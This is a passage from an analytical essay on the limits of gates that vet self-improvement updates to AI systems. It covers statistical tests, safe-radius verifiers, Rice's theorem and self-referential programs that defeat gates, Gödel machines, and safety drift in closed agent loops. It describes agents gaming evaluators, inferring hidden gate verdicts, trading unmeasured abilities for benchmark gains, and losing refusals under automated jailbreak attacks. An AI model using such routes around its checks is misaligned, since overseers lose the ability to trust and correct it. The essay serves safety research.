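A gate can also meet both demands forever by running more tests. Suppose the permitted risk on the *n*th proposal is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which sums to 1 over all proposals. By the millionth proposal, the gate needs about 50 tests to accept half of the safe updates. Wu and colleagues similarly find that the evidence their gate needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. They also note that a gate can avoid the limit by reusing shared evidence if the reuse is justified, as the Two-Gate rule does with its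 validation data.

When the number of tests can't grow, a shrinking error allowance quickly blocks useful changes. In a synthetic setting with at most 512 observations per update, Wu and colleagues calculated that their test would detect a modest improvement 28.7% of the time with an error allowance of 5%. By the tenth attempt, the smaller allowance had reduced the detection rate to 4.6%, and no test could have exceeded 14.6%. They credit earlier work on approving changes to medical software with identifying this problem.

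A strict error budget isn't always worth the extra evaluations it requires. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a gate that relied on a quick screen accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. A gate with a lifetime error budget accepted none, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler gate with a constant 5% error level on each test also accepted none, and needed fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate.

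Gao and colleagues drop the requirement of a finite total, since TRUST limits only the share of accepted changes that are bad. It permits a larger error on the next test when more changes have already been accepted, so progress can continue. But 5% of 10,000 accepted changes is 500 bad ones. That may be acceptable if each slightly lowers accuracy on a benchmark, but not if one of them could disable the agent's oversight.

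Extra tests help only if they can reveal the danger. If an update is harmful only in a situation that none of the tests include, a thousand tests can't distinguish it from a safe update any better than one can.

### The safe-radius verifier

Scrivens's alternative accepts any update that stays close enough to a system already known to be safe. The main example is a small neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Suppose the robot's path never comes within a distance *m* of an obstacle, and changing the parameters by a distance *d* moves the path by at most *Ld*. Any change smaller than

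*r* = *m*/*L*

then moves the path by less than *m*, so the robot still can't hit anything. The accepted updates form a ball of radius *r* around the original parameters. *L* is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast one quantity can change with another.

In one experiment, *m* was 0.326 and the estimate of *L* was 44.57, which gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed updates without error. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation. The guarantee covers only the 100 pairs of start and target positions used to measure the margin.

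These updates were also much smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. The classifiers judged random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, which have a typical total length of 0.155, about 21 times the radius. When Scrivens gave the verifier changes of that size, it accepted none. It accepted all 500 only when the standard deviation was 0.00033, about 30 times smaller. The totals of 87 and 500,000 therefore count different kinds of update, and comparing them gives little evidence about which gate would let a system improve faster.

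### Proof or better information

Any gate that gives a yes-or-no answer defines a set of accepted updates, whether it uses a classifier, a proof or a coin tossed in advance. The theorem covers all such sets, but it assumes that a set with no chance of containing an unsafe proposal also has no chance of containing a safe one. The verifier's ball contains safe proposals and no unsafe ones, which contradicts this assumption. The theorem's limit therefore doesn't apply to the verifier, even though the verifier also gives a yes-or-no answer.

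The overlap disappears whenever the gate has access to everything that determines safety. In Scrivens's framework, a fixed test decides from the parameters alone whether a controller is safe, so the same parameters can't be both safe and unsafe. A gate could therefore accept exactly the safe controllers, with zero risk and 100% acceptance. Scrivens lists perfectly separable updates as an exception, but this exception covers every gate that has access to all the parameters when a fixed test of them defines safety.

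Real overlap occurs when the gate receives less information than that. Some of the classifiers received only 13 summary numbers, such as the average parameter and the overall size of each weight matrix. A safe controller and an unsafe one can have the same values for all 13. A coding agent's gate might face a similar problem if an update's harm depends on what users will ask for next year.

Other classifiers saw all 240 parameters but still had to learn where the safe region was. One deep network classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly, yet on new updates its false-acceptance total was 52, compared with 66 for correct acceptances. The network failed to learn the region from limited data, and overlap can't explain that failure. Scrivens reports that all eighteen configurations tested on this controller failed the two demands. However, most used a fixed threshold, and a constant positive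 error rate automatically violates the risk demand.

A comparison with three gates from safe reinforcement learning shows how much a gate's performance depends on the information it has. One of them, a safety shield, rejects any candidate that breaks a constraint in simulation. With short simulations, it accepted 54 unsafe updates and 146 safe ones over 200 steps. With access to the full safety test, it accepted no unsafe updates and 78 safe ones. The shield used no proof about nearby parameters. It made no errors at the larger update size, where the ball failed, because it ran the test that defined safety. A Lyapunov-style gate with the same access still accepted 52 unsafe updates.

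Proof gives the verifier a guarantee that a learned classifier lacks. A classifier can reproduce the verifier exactly by taking the distance from the original controller as its input and using *r* as its threshold, but someone still has to know that *r* is safe. If 200 random updates inside a ball all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 15,000 failures in a million updates. A valid bound on *L* rules out all of these failures. The verifier depends on information about the controller's margin and sensitivity, which a proof extends to updates nobody has tested. Such proofs won't be available for every safe update, since no program can decide in general which changes are improvements.

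### The test on GPT-2

Scrivens's companion theory paper applies the verifier to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The experiment used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, here with 147,456 adjustable parameters. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. This tests whether the model still works, but a model could pass while becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests.

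The zero-risk claim depends on an estimate of *L* from 100 random directions, multiplied by a safety factor of 5. Random directions are a poor way to find the steepest slope, because in 147,456 dimensions the slope along a typical one is only about 1/384 of the steepest. A system that improves itself by following gradients won't move at random. A provable bound exists for this type of network, but it would allow only about 3.5 training steps before the model left the safe region.

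All 50 random updates inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. The reported acceptance rate of 35.2% is 50 divided by those 142 safe updates, so it depends on how many updates the experimenter tested on each side of the boundary. If the experimenter had tested 200 updates inside the ball instead of 50, and all had been safe, the rate would have been 68%.

The largest system for which Scrivens reports a provable constant has 17,408 parameters, but it is a larger version of the robot controller, not a language model.

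### Chains of small safe regions

A system that reaches the edge of its ball can stop, measure its safety margin again and draw a new ball around its current parameters. The original proof doesn't guarantee that this will take the system beyond the first ball, although Scrivens presents it as a route to unlimited safe improvement. Suppose the system moves 90% of the way to the edge each time, and the margin shrinks as fast as the bound allows. Each new radius is then a tenth of the last, and the distances are 0.9*r*, 0.09*r*, 0.009*r* and so on, which add up to *r*, the radius of the first ball. The system gets further only if a new safety test shows that the margin has shrunk less than the bound allows, or if *L* turns out to be smaller at the new position.

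The experiments showed both growth and stalling. On a simulated robot arm, ten balls moved the controller about 17 times the first ball's radius on average. In a representative run, the radius grew from 0.074 to 0.780. But a controller counted as safe on this task if its average reward stayed above a threshold, so raising the average reward also increased the safety margin by definition.

When Scrivens added obstacles, so that safety and reward were separate, the radius in a representative run fell from 0.084 to 0.005. The reward stopped improving after the sixth ball, and the last three balls together moved the controller only 0.008. In one of five repetitions, the gate also accepted six unsafe updates out of 400 checks. An exact bound would have prevented this, so either the estimated constants must have been too low or the margin measurements must have been incomplete.

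Provable regions are much smaller for larger networks. As the robot controller grew from 84 to 17,408 parameters, the provable radius fell from 0.0090 to 0.00003. The permitted change to each parameter fell by a factor of about 4,000, because a random update is also spread over more parameters. Scrivens reports a much gentler decline, roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, but that figure uses estimated constants. The small controller would need at least 111 balls of fixed radius to travel a distance of 1, and the large one would need more than 30,000.

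The decline depends on the design. The reported trajectory constant stayed at 45.7 for simple feedforward controllers with 130 to 4,610 parameters. Changing fewer parts at once also helps. When only the time constants of the 240-parameter controller change, the safe radius is 37 times larger than when the whole network changes, although this advantage falls to 9 times with 2,688 parameters.

In Scrivens's largest chain, training could adjust about 1.26 million of the 7.6 billion parameters in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The ball check accepted 158 of 200 training steps, and the other 42 went to a safety test of ten hostile prompts, which the model always passed. The weights travelled 234 times the radius. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and was unsafe at the end of the run. The margin was the share of prompts passed, which can jump when a tiny change in the weights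 alters one word of an answer. It therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so staying within the radius doesn't guarantee that the next update is safe.

### Regions that protect several abilities

Safe regions can have shapes other than balls. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest connected region in which a model still meets a chosen standard. Finding it exactly is intractable, so they search for large regions of simpler shapes, such as boxes that give each weight its own permitted range. If a training update would take the model outside the region, their method moves the update back inside instead of rejecting it. In experiments on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to new languages, it matched or beat standard methods of preventing forgetting. *SafeAdapt* (2026) also computes a certified box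 around a policy trained by reinforcement learning. If the original policy isn't safe, there is no region and the algorithm stops.

These certificates still depend on data. When safety is judged by average performance on all future inputs, a finite sample leaves some probability that the region isn't safe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate an upper limit on that probability. A large region can also fail to be useful if most of its room lies in directions that don't improve the next skill.

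To protect several abilities, the system must stay within the safe region for each one. Suppose one weight can change by −1 to 3 without harming coding, and by −2 to 1 without harming planning. The gate certifies only changes from −1 to 1 as safe for both, and protecting more abilities can narrow that range but not widen it. If the next improvement in coding needs a change of 2, the gate will block it, even if another change elsewhere in the network could have kept planning intact.

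## A limit on programs that judge improvement

No gate can correctly judge every update, even with full access to the update's code and noise-free measurements. Whether an update is an improvement depends on what the new program will do, and no program can predict that in every case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for self-improving systems.

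In the paper's model, an agent is any program, including its weights. Each agent has a true score that depends only on its behaviour and doesn't have to be calculable. The gate is a program that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement, and always finishes with a verdict. A gate is sound if it never accepts an update that fails to raise the true score, and complete if it never rejects one that raises it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, but the first theorem is that no gate can have both.

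A simple score is enough for the proof. An agent scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0, including when it runs forever. Suppose the current agent outputs 0 and so scores 0. A replacement is then an improvement exactly when it outputs 1.

The difficulty comes from requiring the gate to finish. Without that requirement, the gate could run the replacement and accept it if the output is 1. Such a gate would accept every improvement and nothing else, but it would run forever if the replacement never stopped.

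### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a gate is both sound and complete. We can write a program *q* that runs the gate on *q* itself, outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and outputs 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The gate always accepts or rejects, so it can't be both sound and complete.

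*q* has to give the gate *q*'s own code, which looks suspicious because a program can't contain a full literal copy of itself plus anything else. The copy alone would be as long as the whole program. But a program can contain instructions for rebuilding itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The quine stores a template with a gap, then fills the gap with the template.

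Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalizes this. For any computable procedure that rewrites programs, some program behaves the same before and after the rewriting. Its text may change, as it would if the procedure added a comment to every program. To get *q*, we apply the theorem to a procedure that turns any program *e* into "run the gate on *e* and do the opposite of the verdict". The resulting program *q* does the opposite of the gate's verdict on *q*.

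The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the following proof. Call the rewriting procedure *f*. For any program *x*, let *D*(*x*) be the program that runs *x* on *x*'s own code, then runs the output as a program. Let *k* be a program that turns *x* into *f*(*D*(*x*)). Then *D*(*k*) runs *k* on *k*'s own code, gets *f*(*D*(*k*)), and runs it. So *D*(*k*) behaves exactly like its rewritten version.

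Every gate is wrong about infinitely many updates. If a gate were wrong about only finitely many, a developer could make it perfect by adding a table with the right verdict for each, but no perfect gate exists. Fixing a gate's mistakes one at a time therefore won't make it perfect.

The theorem also covers more realistic scores, such as average reward or success on a benchmark. Moser and colleagues assume only that the score depends on behaviour alone and that some possible agent scores higher than another. The score doesn't have to be a single number. A developer could define an improvement as a change that raises the coding or planning score and lowers neither, and there would still be no gate that could accept every such change and reject all others.

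### What the result adds to Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a gate that always judges improvement correctly. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others don't, no program can decide in every case whether another program has it.

The usual proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computation will ever stop. No program can solve this problem in general. For any computation, one can build a replacement agent that runs it and then outputs 1. This agent is an improvement if and only if the computation stops, so a perfect gate would solve the halting problem. For example, the computation could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. The gate would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, and it could settle in the same way any other conjecture that a computer could refute by finding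 one counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem alone to show that no program can decide in general which successors meet a performance target. They also prove that a suitably designed self-modifying program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. Such a system could reach every possible improvement but would have no general way to check whether a given successor was one.

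Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They argue that it adds a concrete program that exploits the gate, a formal counterpart of an agent gaming its evaluator. One well-known proof of Rice's theorem already uses Kleene's theorem to build the same kind of program, so this addition is less new than it sounds. The paper's results about searching for improvements, and about limits that restore a guarantee, go further beyond Rice's theorem. Moser and colleagues also formalised their main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

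### Searching for a single improvement

A self-improving system doesn't need to judge every possible update. It might only need to find one improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one. Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to this easier task, but the task is also impossible, even if the search program can read the code that generates the proposals.

The proof uses a generator whose first proposal is a program *q* and whose other proposals are all copies of the current agent, which scores 0. When *q* runs, it runs the search program on this generator, then outputs 0 if the search program chose *q* and 1 otherwise. *q* has to refer to the generator that proposes it, and Kleene's theorem again makes this self-reference possible.

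The search program then fails whatever it does. If it chooses *q*, it has chosen a program that scores 0. If it chooses a copy of the current agent, nothing has improved. If it reports that the list contains no improvement, it is wrong, because *q* outputs 1.

### Random, hidden and human gates

A gate could flip coins so that *q* can't predict its verdict. Suppose that, for every update, the gate is right with a probability of at least two thirds. If all its runs stop, it can flip only a limited number of coins for each update. With ten coins, for example, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and the gate gives the right verdict on at least 683 of them. An ordinary program could try every sequence and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which is impossible, so the random gate can't exist either.

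Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an agent to construct *q*, but *q* still exists. Moser and colleagues add that secrecy tends to weaken over time, because an agent can learn to predict the gate's verdicts from past verdicts or leaked comments. A gate that changes over time has the same problem, since in each state it is a fixed program with its own mistakes.

The proof with *q* doesn't apply if the system generates its proposals without any information about the gate. But Rice's theorem holds even without an adversary, so withholding that information can't by itself make a gate right about every program. Secrecy and independence may still be very useful, because a developer cares mostly about the updates the system is likely to propose.

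The theorem doesn't apply to human judgement because a person isn't a program that always halts. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But it doesn't show that people can do what the theorem forbids, and a reviewer with a deadline can't predict what an arbitrary program will do any better than a gate can. A reviewer can, however, use information that the gate never receives, such as user complaints about last month's update, and can refuse to consider code that nobody understands.

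### Time limits and a finite list

The guarantee holds again if developers limit how long each agent may run and how many proposals the system considers. The bounded score counts only what an agent achieves within the time limit. A search program can then run every proposal until it finishes or runs out of time, and return the first one whose bounded score is higher than the current agent's. The program also needs a time limit on generating proposals, because a faulty generator might otherwise run forever.

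Suppose a search allows one minute to generate each of 20 proposals, ten minutes to run each one, and ten minutes to run the current agent. It finishes within 230 minutes, and any proposal it returns raises the bounded score. If every proposal arrives on time and at least one raises the bounded score, the search finds one that does.

A program that does the opposite of the verdict is now harmless, because it would have to run the search inside itself, which takes longer than its ten minutes, so it runs out of time and scores 0. An agent might guess the verdict instead of calculating it, but the search program runs the agent anyway and records whether it outputs 1 in time.

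The limits can vary with the agent and the generator, as long as the search program can calculate them in advance, so a developer could give more complicated agents more time. The impossibility returns only when the score depends on behaviour beyond every limit the gate has fixed in advance.

If an agent interacts with an environment, a gate can calculate its score exactly only under further restrictions. Moser and colleagues assume a finite number of steps, actions and observations, a time limit on each step, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The gate can then average over every possible history. But if each of 20 steps can produce ten observations, there may be 10²⁰ histories. In practice a developer would test a sample of them, so the statistical limits on gates would apply again.

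### Higher scores from a worse agent

The restored guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the bounded score and lower the true one. With six tasks, the series takes three updates.

The first agent solves all six tasks but takes longer than the time limit on each, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each update makes the agent solve one task quickly and stop solving another.

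| Accepted updates | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates. It can't detect the losses because it never recorded the slow solutions as successes. The construction doesn't require self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate.

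A system with several abilities can improve on measured tasks while getting worse at unmeasured ones. Suppose three of the tasks are bug fixes and three are planning projects. Each update speeds up a bug fix but leaves the agent unable to complete one of the projects. After three updates, the agent is fast at coding but can't plan at all. Separate scores for coding and planning wouldn't reveal the loss, and a rule that no ability's score may fall wouldn't prevent it, because the measured planning score is 0 throughout.

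The damage is limited because any task that an agent solves within the time limit also counts towards its true score, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded one. After the third update both are 3, and any update that the gate accepts from there must raise both. But the true score could have fallen much faster. If a single update had made the agent solve one task quickly and fail the other five, the bounded score would have risen from 0 to 1 while the true score fell from 6 to 1. The true score can also fall below the bounded one if the tests sometimes give credit for failures, as a leaky test suite does.

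A longer time limit would have revealed the losses, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit in each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. This detects losses only on tasks the benchmark includes. If it contains no planning projects, giving the agent more time won't show that it can no longer plan. It is still unknown how quickly such losses could build up when an agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

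The construction proves that such losses are possible, but it does not prove that they are common. The same gate would also accept an update that made one task faster and left the others unchanged.

### The Gödel machine

A gate can also require a proof that an update is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future success and takes computing time into account.

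The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the change now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is beneficial according to the old one.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that its utility is higher than that of waiting for a better one. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the utility of waiting already includes any better rewrites it would find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise utility from 100 to 110 and prevent further changes, while waiting would lead to a rewrite worth 130. The machine shouldn't be able to prove that the first rewrite is better, because waiting has the higher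 utility.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, because inconsistent axioms imply every statement, but consistent axioms can still be false. If a coding agent of this kind had a false axiom that users will only ever ask for bug fixes, it might prove that it should delete its planning software to save time. Even with true axioms, the machine may discard abilities it doesn't need to maintain its utility. Schmidhuber notes that if an environment rewards endless repetition of one simple action, the machine may delete most of its initial software, including the proof searcher.

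### Improvements that a proof checker misses

A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that every gate that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many true improvements. Given unlimited time, a program could list every update that such a gate would ever accept by generating and checking every possible proof, but no program can list all the true improvements.

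To see why, consider the simple score again and a replacement that immediately outputs 1. This replacement improves on exactly the agents that score 0, so a complete list of improvements would eventually identify every such agent. Running all agents side by side would eventually identify every agent that scores 1. Together, these procedures would determine any agent's score, which Rice's theorem rules out. The gate's list must therefore leave out some true improvements. It must leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, a programmer could complete the list by adding them by hand.

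The difficulty in this example is proving that the current agent is bad, since it might run forever without outputting 1. If the developers already know that the current agent outputs 0, a record of the replacement's run is enough to prove an improvement, and a proof checker can recognize every improvement.

With a more demanding score, a proof checker misses improvements even over an agent that it can prove is bad. Suppose an agent scores 1 only if it answers every possible input with a number. If a program could list all such agents, we could write another agent that takes an input *n*, runs the *n*th agent on the list with that input, and adds 1 to the answer. The new agent would also answer every input with a number, but it would differ from every agent on the list, so no such list can be complete. A program can list the agents that a proof checker accepts, so the checker must miss infinitely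 many that score 1. Many practical requirements also cover every possible input, such as never deleting a user's files whatever the request.

Schmidhuber anticipated the objection from Rice's theorem and argued that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine with a limited lifetime. The machine also doesn't need to calculate exact utilities, only to prove which option is better. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief time the change takes. This is a good reason to expect some provable improvements, especially small ones, but it doesn't show how many useful changes to a large neural network would have proofs short enough to find.

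Schmidhuber also argued that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers often improve programs by testing them, without proofs. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have also improved through testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on external benchmarks rather than proofs.

### Systems that certify their own generality

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to whether an AI system can certify that it has general intelligence. The paper defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. An agent must meet nine conditions, including succeeding at most tasks, learning from experience, combining skills and respecting constraints. Majumdar concludes that no program can decide from an agent's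 code whether the agent meets all nine. Plans for recursive self-improvement that rely on an agent certifying itself or its successor would then be "ill-posed".

Majumdar argues convincingly that whether an agent qualifies depends on its particular mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has to succeed on 95% of tasks and currently succeeds on 99%. If a task that it always fails takes up an extra 5% of its work, its success rate drops to about 94%, and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small shifts can have this effect, but the proof requires a shift larger than the permitted failure rate. This agent would still qualify after any shift of up to 4%.

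The argument that certification is impossible has a more serious gap. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, but Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks with known probabilities, an evaluator can run an agent on each task until its budget runs out and calculate its average performance, much as in the bounded setting of Moser and colleagues. With infinitely many tasks, the evaluator could test enough of them to cover 99.9% of the probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, this would give the agent's average performance to within 0.001, leaving doubt only about agents very close to the pass mark.

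A narrower version of the claim holds. A certifying program can't judge every agent correctly if it is fast enough to run inside the agents and still leave them enough time to do well on their tasks. An agent could run the program on its own code, fail every task if the verdict is "general", and do its best otherwise, so either verdict would be wrong. An outside evaluator with far more computing power avoids this problem, because the agent would run out of time before it could learn the verdict. An agent that certifies successors with the same computing budget as it has doesn't have that advantage.

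### What the worst-case results leave open

These theorems don't rule out sustained self-improvement, because a system may never propose the programs its gate fails on. A gate may also reject many good updates and still accept enough for steady progress. Developers can avoid much of the problem by allowing only kinds of update whose effects they can prove.

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* describes such a case. A compiler translates programs from a language that people write into one that machines run. For some compilers, researchers have proved that the translated program always behaves like the original. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own code, and the same theorem guarantees that the new version is correct too. By induction, the compiler remains correct after any number of rounds of self-compilation. CakeML is a verified compiler that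 has compiled itself in this way.

This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because nobody has to judge arbitrary programs. Every new version comes from a translation that preserves behaviour. The proof doesn't guarantee that each version is faster, but developers can measure speed and keep only the faster ones. The post proposes extending the approach to compilers that search through many programs in parallel, which would be closer to how engineers improve the software that runs AI.

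The remaining risk is that the proof covers the wrong requirements. In the post's example, an email server is allowed to list an employee's messages in any order. The server could meet this requirement and still leak private information by choosing the order based on what is in the boss's inbox. Even with a fixed order, it could leak information if its reply time depended on the boss's messages. Similarly, a coding agent whose patches are all proven correct could still reveal one customer's code to another through the order in which it lists their files.

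## Whether safety drifts as a system retrains or edits itself

No theorem like the one for verified compilers guarantees that a language model will keep its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If the model repeatedly retrains on its own output, that tendency will last only if something in the training process maintains it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a group of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanged safety, which they call a "trilemma". If they are right, a group that keeps learning from its own interactions, with no human correction, must become less safe.

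### The information argument

The argument represents a system as a probability distribution over all possible texts. A second, ideal distribution represents what the system would write if it met human safety standards perfectly, and this distribution puts almost all of its probability on a set of safe texts. In each round, the agents generate text, filter it by their own criteria, and draw *N* samples from what is left. Each agent then retrains to make those samples as likely as possible.

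Isolation means that the system's next state depends on its current state and on chance, but not on the ideal distribution. Human values shaped the original training but have no further influence. The successive states then form a Markov chain, in which each state depends on the past only through the previous one.

If each version of a system learns only from the version before it, the data-processing inequality implies that information about human values can't increase from one version to the next. For example, suppose developers trained an agent to ask before deleting files. If a later version retains no trace of that preference, its successors can recover it only by luck.

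The inequality allows the amount of information to stay the same. An agent that stores a copy of its original weights never loses what they contain. Two of the remedies that Wang, Li and colleagues propose use this. One returns the system to a stored checkpoint when it has drifted too far, and the other filters its data with hard-coded rules. A checkpoint stored at the start, or a rule written before the first round, brings in no new information about human values, so both remedies are compatible with isolation as the paper defines it, although the paper presents them as ways to break the closed loop.

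An agent can also have information about human values without acting on it. If it reversed every preference it had learned, it would keep all the information and do the opposite of what people wanted. Behaviour can improve without new information. Suppose 90% of an isolated system's outputs are safe, and its own filter keeps every safe output but only a tenth of the unsafe ones. If the system retrains on what remains, about 98.9% of its outputs are safe after one round and 99.9% after two.

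The example works only while the filter stays accurate, which is hard to maintain when the same model writes the outputs and judges them. He, Zuo and colleagues studied self-rewarded mathematics training and found that the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. A closed system can therefore become less safe, but the information argument doesn't prove that it must.

### How rare behaviour disappears

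The paper's other argument is about sampling. If a behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that a round's *N* samples contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose each round uses 10,000 samples, and the coding agent declines to publish unreviewed code in one sample out of 10,000. About 37% of rounds will have no example of declining. If the behaviour were ten times as common, fewer than 0.01% of rounds would have no example of it.

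A behaviour missing from a round's training sample gets no direct support from that round's training. To conclude that it fades, Wang, Li and colleagues also assume that when neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, its expected probability falls by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. Their theorem assumes that the system already almost never produces some kind of safe output that the ideal distribution contains. It doesn't prove that every isolated system reaches that stage.

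The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. If a system copies the frequencies in its sample, the behaviour appears about 1.6 times on average in the rounds that include it. These gains exactly balance the losses, so its average probability never changes. A behaviour that disappears can't return, so rare behaviours almost always vanish eventually, whether they are safe or unsafe. If 99% of such a system's outputs are safe at the start, it has a 99% chance of eventually producing only safe outputs and a 1% chance of producing only unsafe ones.

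Safety falls on average only if something biases the changes in that direction, and the kind of work the system practises may do so. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made later agents more likely to act and less likely to refuse. An agent that mostly completes ordinary programming tasks sees many examples of doing what the user asks and few of refusing.

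The paper's measure of safety creates a further difficulty. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution,

Σ π\*(*z*) ln(π\*(*z*)/*P*(*z*)),

where π\*(*z*) is the ideal probability of a text *z* and *P*(*z*) is the system's. Suppose the ideal is to refuse a certain request, using each of two polite phrasings half the time. A system that always refuses but uses one phrasing 99% of the time has a divergence of about 1.6. A system that uses the phrasings equally but gives a harmful answer 10% of the time has a divergence of about 0.1. By this measure the system that sometimes gives harmful answers is much safer. Wang, Li and colleagues do distinguish losing variety among safe outputs from leaking into unsafe ones, but their theorem counts both as safety decline.

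They also compare the decline in safety to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder grows in an isolated system. The comparison is hard to follow because they describe safety as a highly ordered state, but also count endless repetition of one phrase as a failure, even though it is more ordered still.

### Twenty rounds without outside correction

The experiments are better evidence of drift than the theorem is. Wang, Li and colleagues built two closed systems from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and ran each for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner set problems for a solver, and both were trained on the results by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in a memory for later use.

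The safety test after each round used 50 harmful requests, generated by an automated attack designed to get past refusals. Another model rated the harm in each reply from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the reinforcement-learning system, the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the attack succeeded more and more often. The memory system also became easier to attack, but more slowly. Both systems got worse at choosing true answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The memory system declined faster on this test, possibly because the agents stored one another's mistakes and then relied on them.

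A score of 3.6 before the first round means that the attack was already effective, so the experiment shows weak defences getting weaker rather than a safe model becoming dangerous. The experiment also has no comparison group. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning can erode safety behaviour too. If a copy of Qwen3-8B had been trained for just as long on problems written by people, its safety might have declined by the same amount, in which case isolation would not be the cause.

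The paper also draws on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. There, agents elaborated an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and some added details to a thread that proposed destroying human civilisation. These are selected cases, and the paper doesn't count how common they were. It attributes the second case to the growing conversation gradually outweighing the agents' safety training, which could happen even to a model that never changes itself.

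*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites reports of similar declines in safety in other systems after changes to models, memories, tools and workflows. Most of this evidence comes from text and code. The exception is SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. Its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey nevertheless leaves open whether a loop with no human input can preserve safety.

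### Which signals come from outside

Chen, Feng and colleagues read the trilemma as a constraint on design rather than a universal empirical law. On this reading, a developer should ask which kinds of update remain possible, what oversight or other safeguard governs each one, and how much usefulness is lost by blocking the risky ones. That loss can be large. They describe tests on SkillMisevo-Bench, a benchmark for agents that save skills for later use, in which some of the tasks the agents learn from are deliberately malicious. A defence called SafeEvolve cut the success rate of attacks in fresh sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents' success on harmless tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

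*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that a closed system can't keep getting more capable merely by training on its own output. A new model that learns to reproduce the old model's outputs exactly is the same model. If it learns from a finite sample of those outputs, it will differ slightly, but nothing makes the difference an improvement. Open-ended improvement needs some standard that can show the current model to be wrong.

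This standard doesn't have to come from people. Zenil and colleagues mention experiments, measurements, proof checkers and programs that either run correctly or don't. A program given the rules of Go can improve by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won regardless of the program's own evaluation. The rules contain all the information needed for perfect play, but the program has to search and practise to use it.

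Zenil and colleagues argue that a credible self-improving system needs both a standard and a process that proposes changes and tests them against it. They call this requirement symbolic model synthesis, which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and checking their consequences. A neural network that actually does this would meet the requirement.

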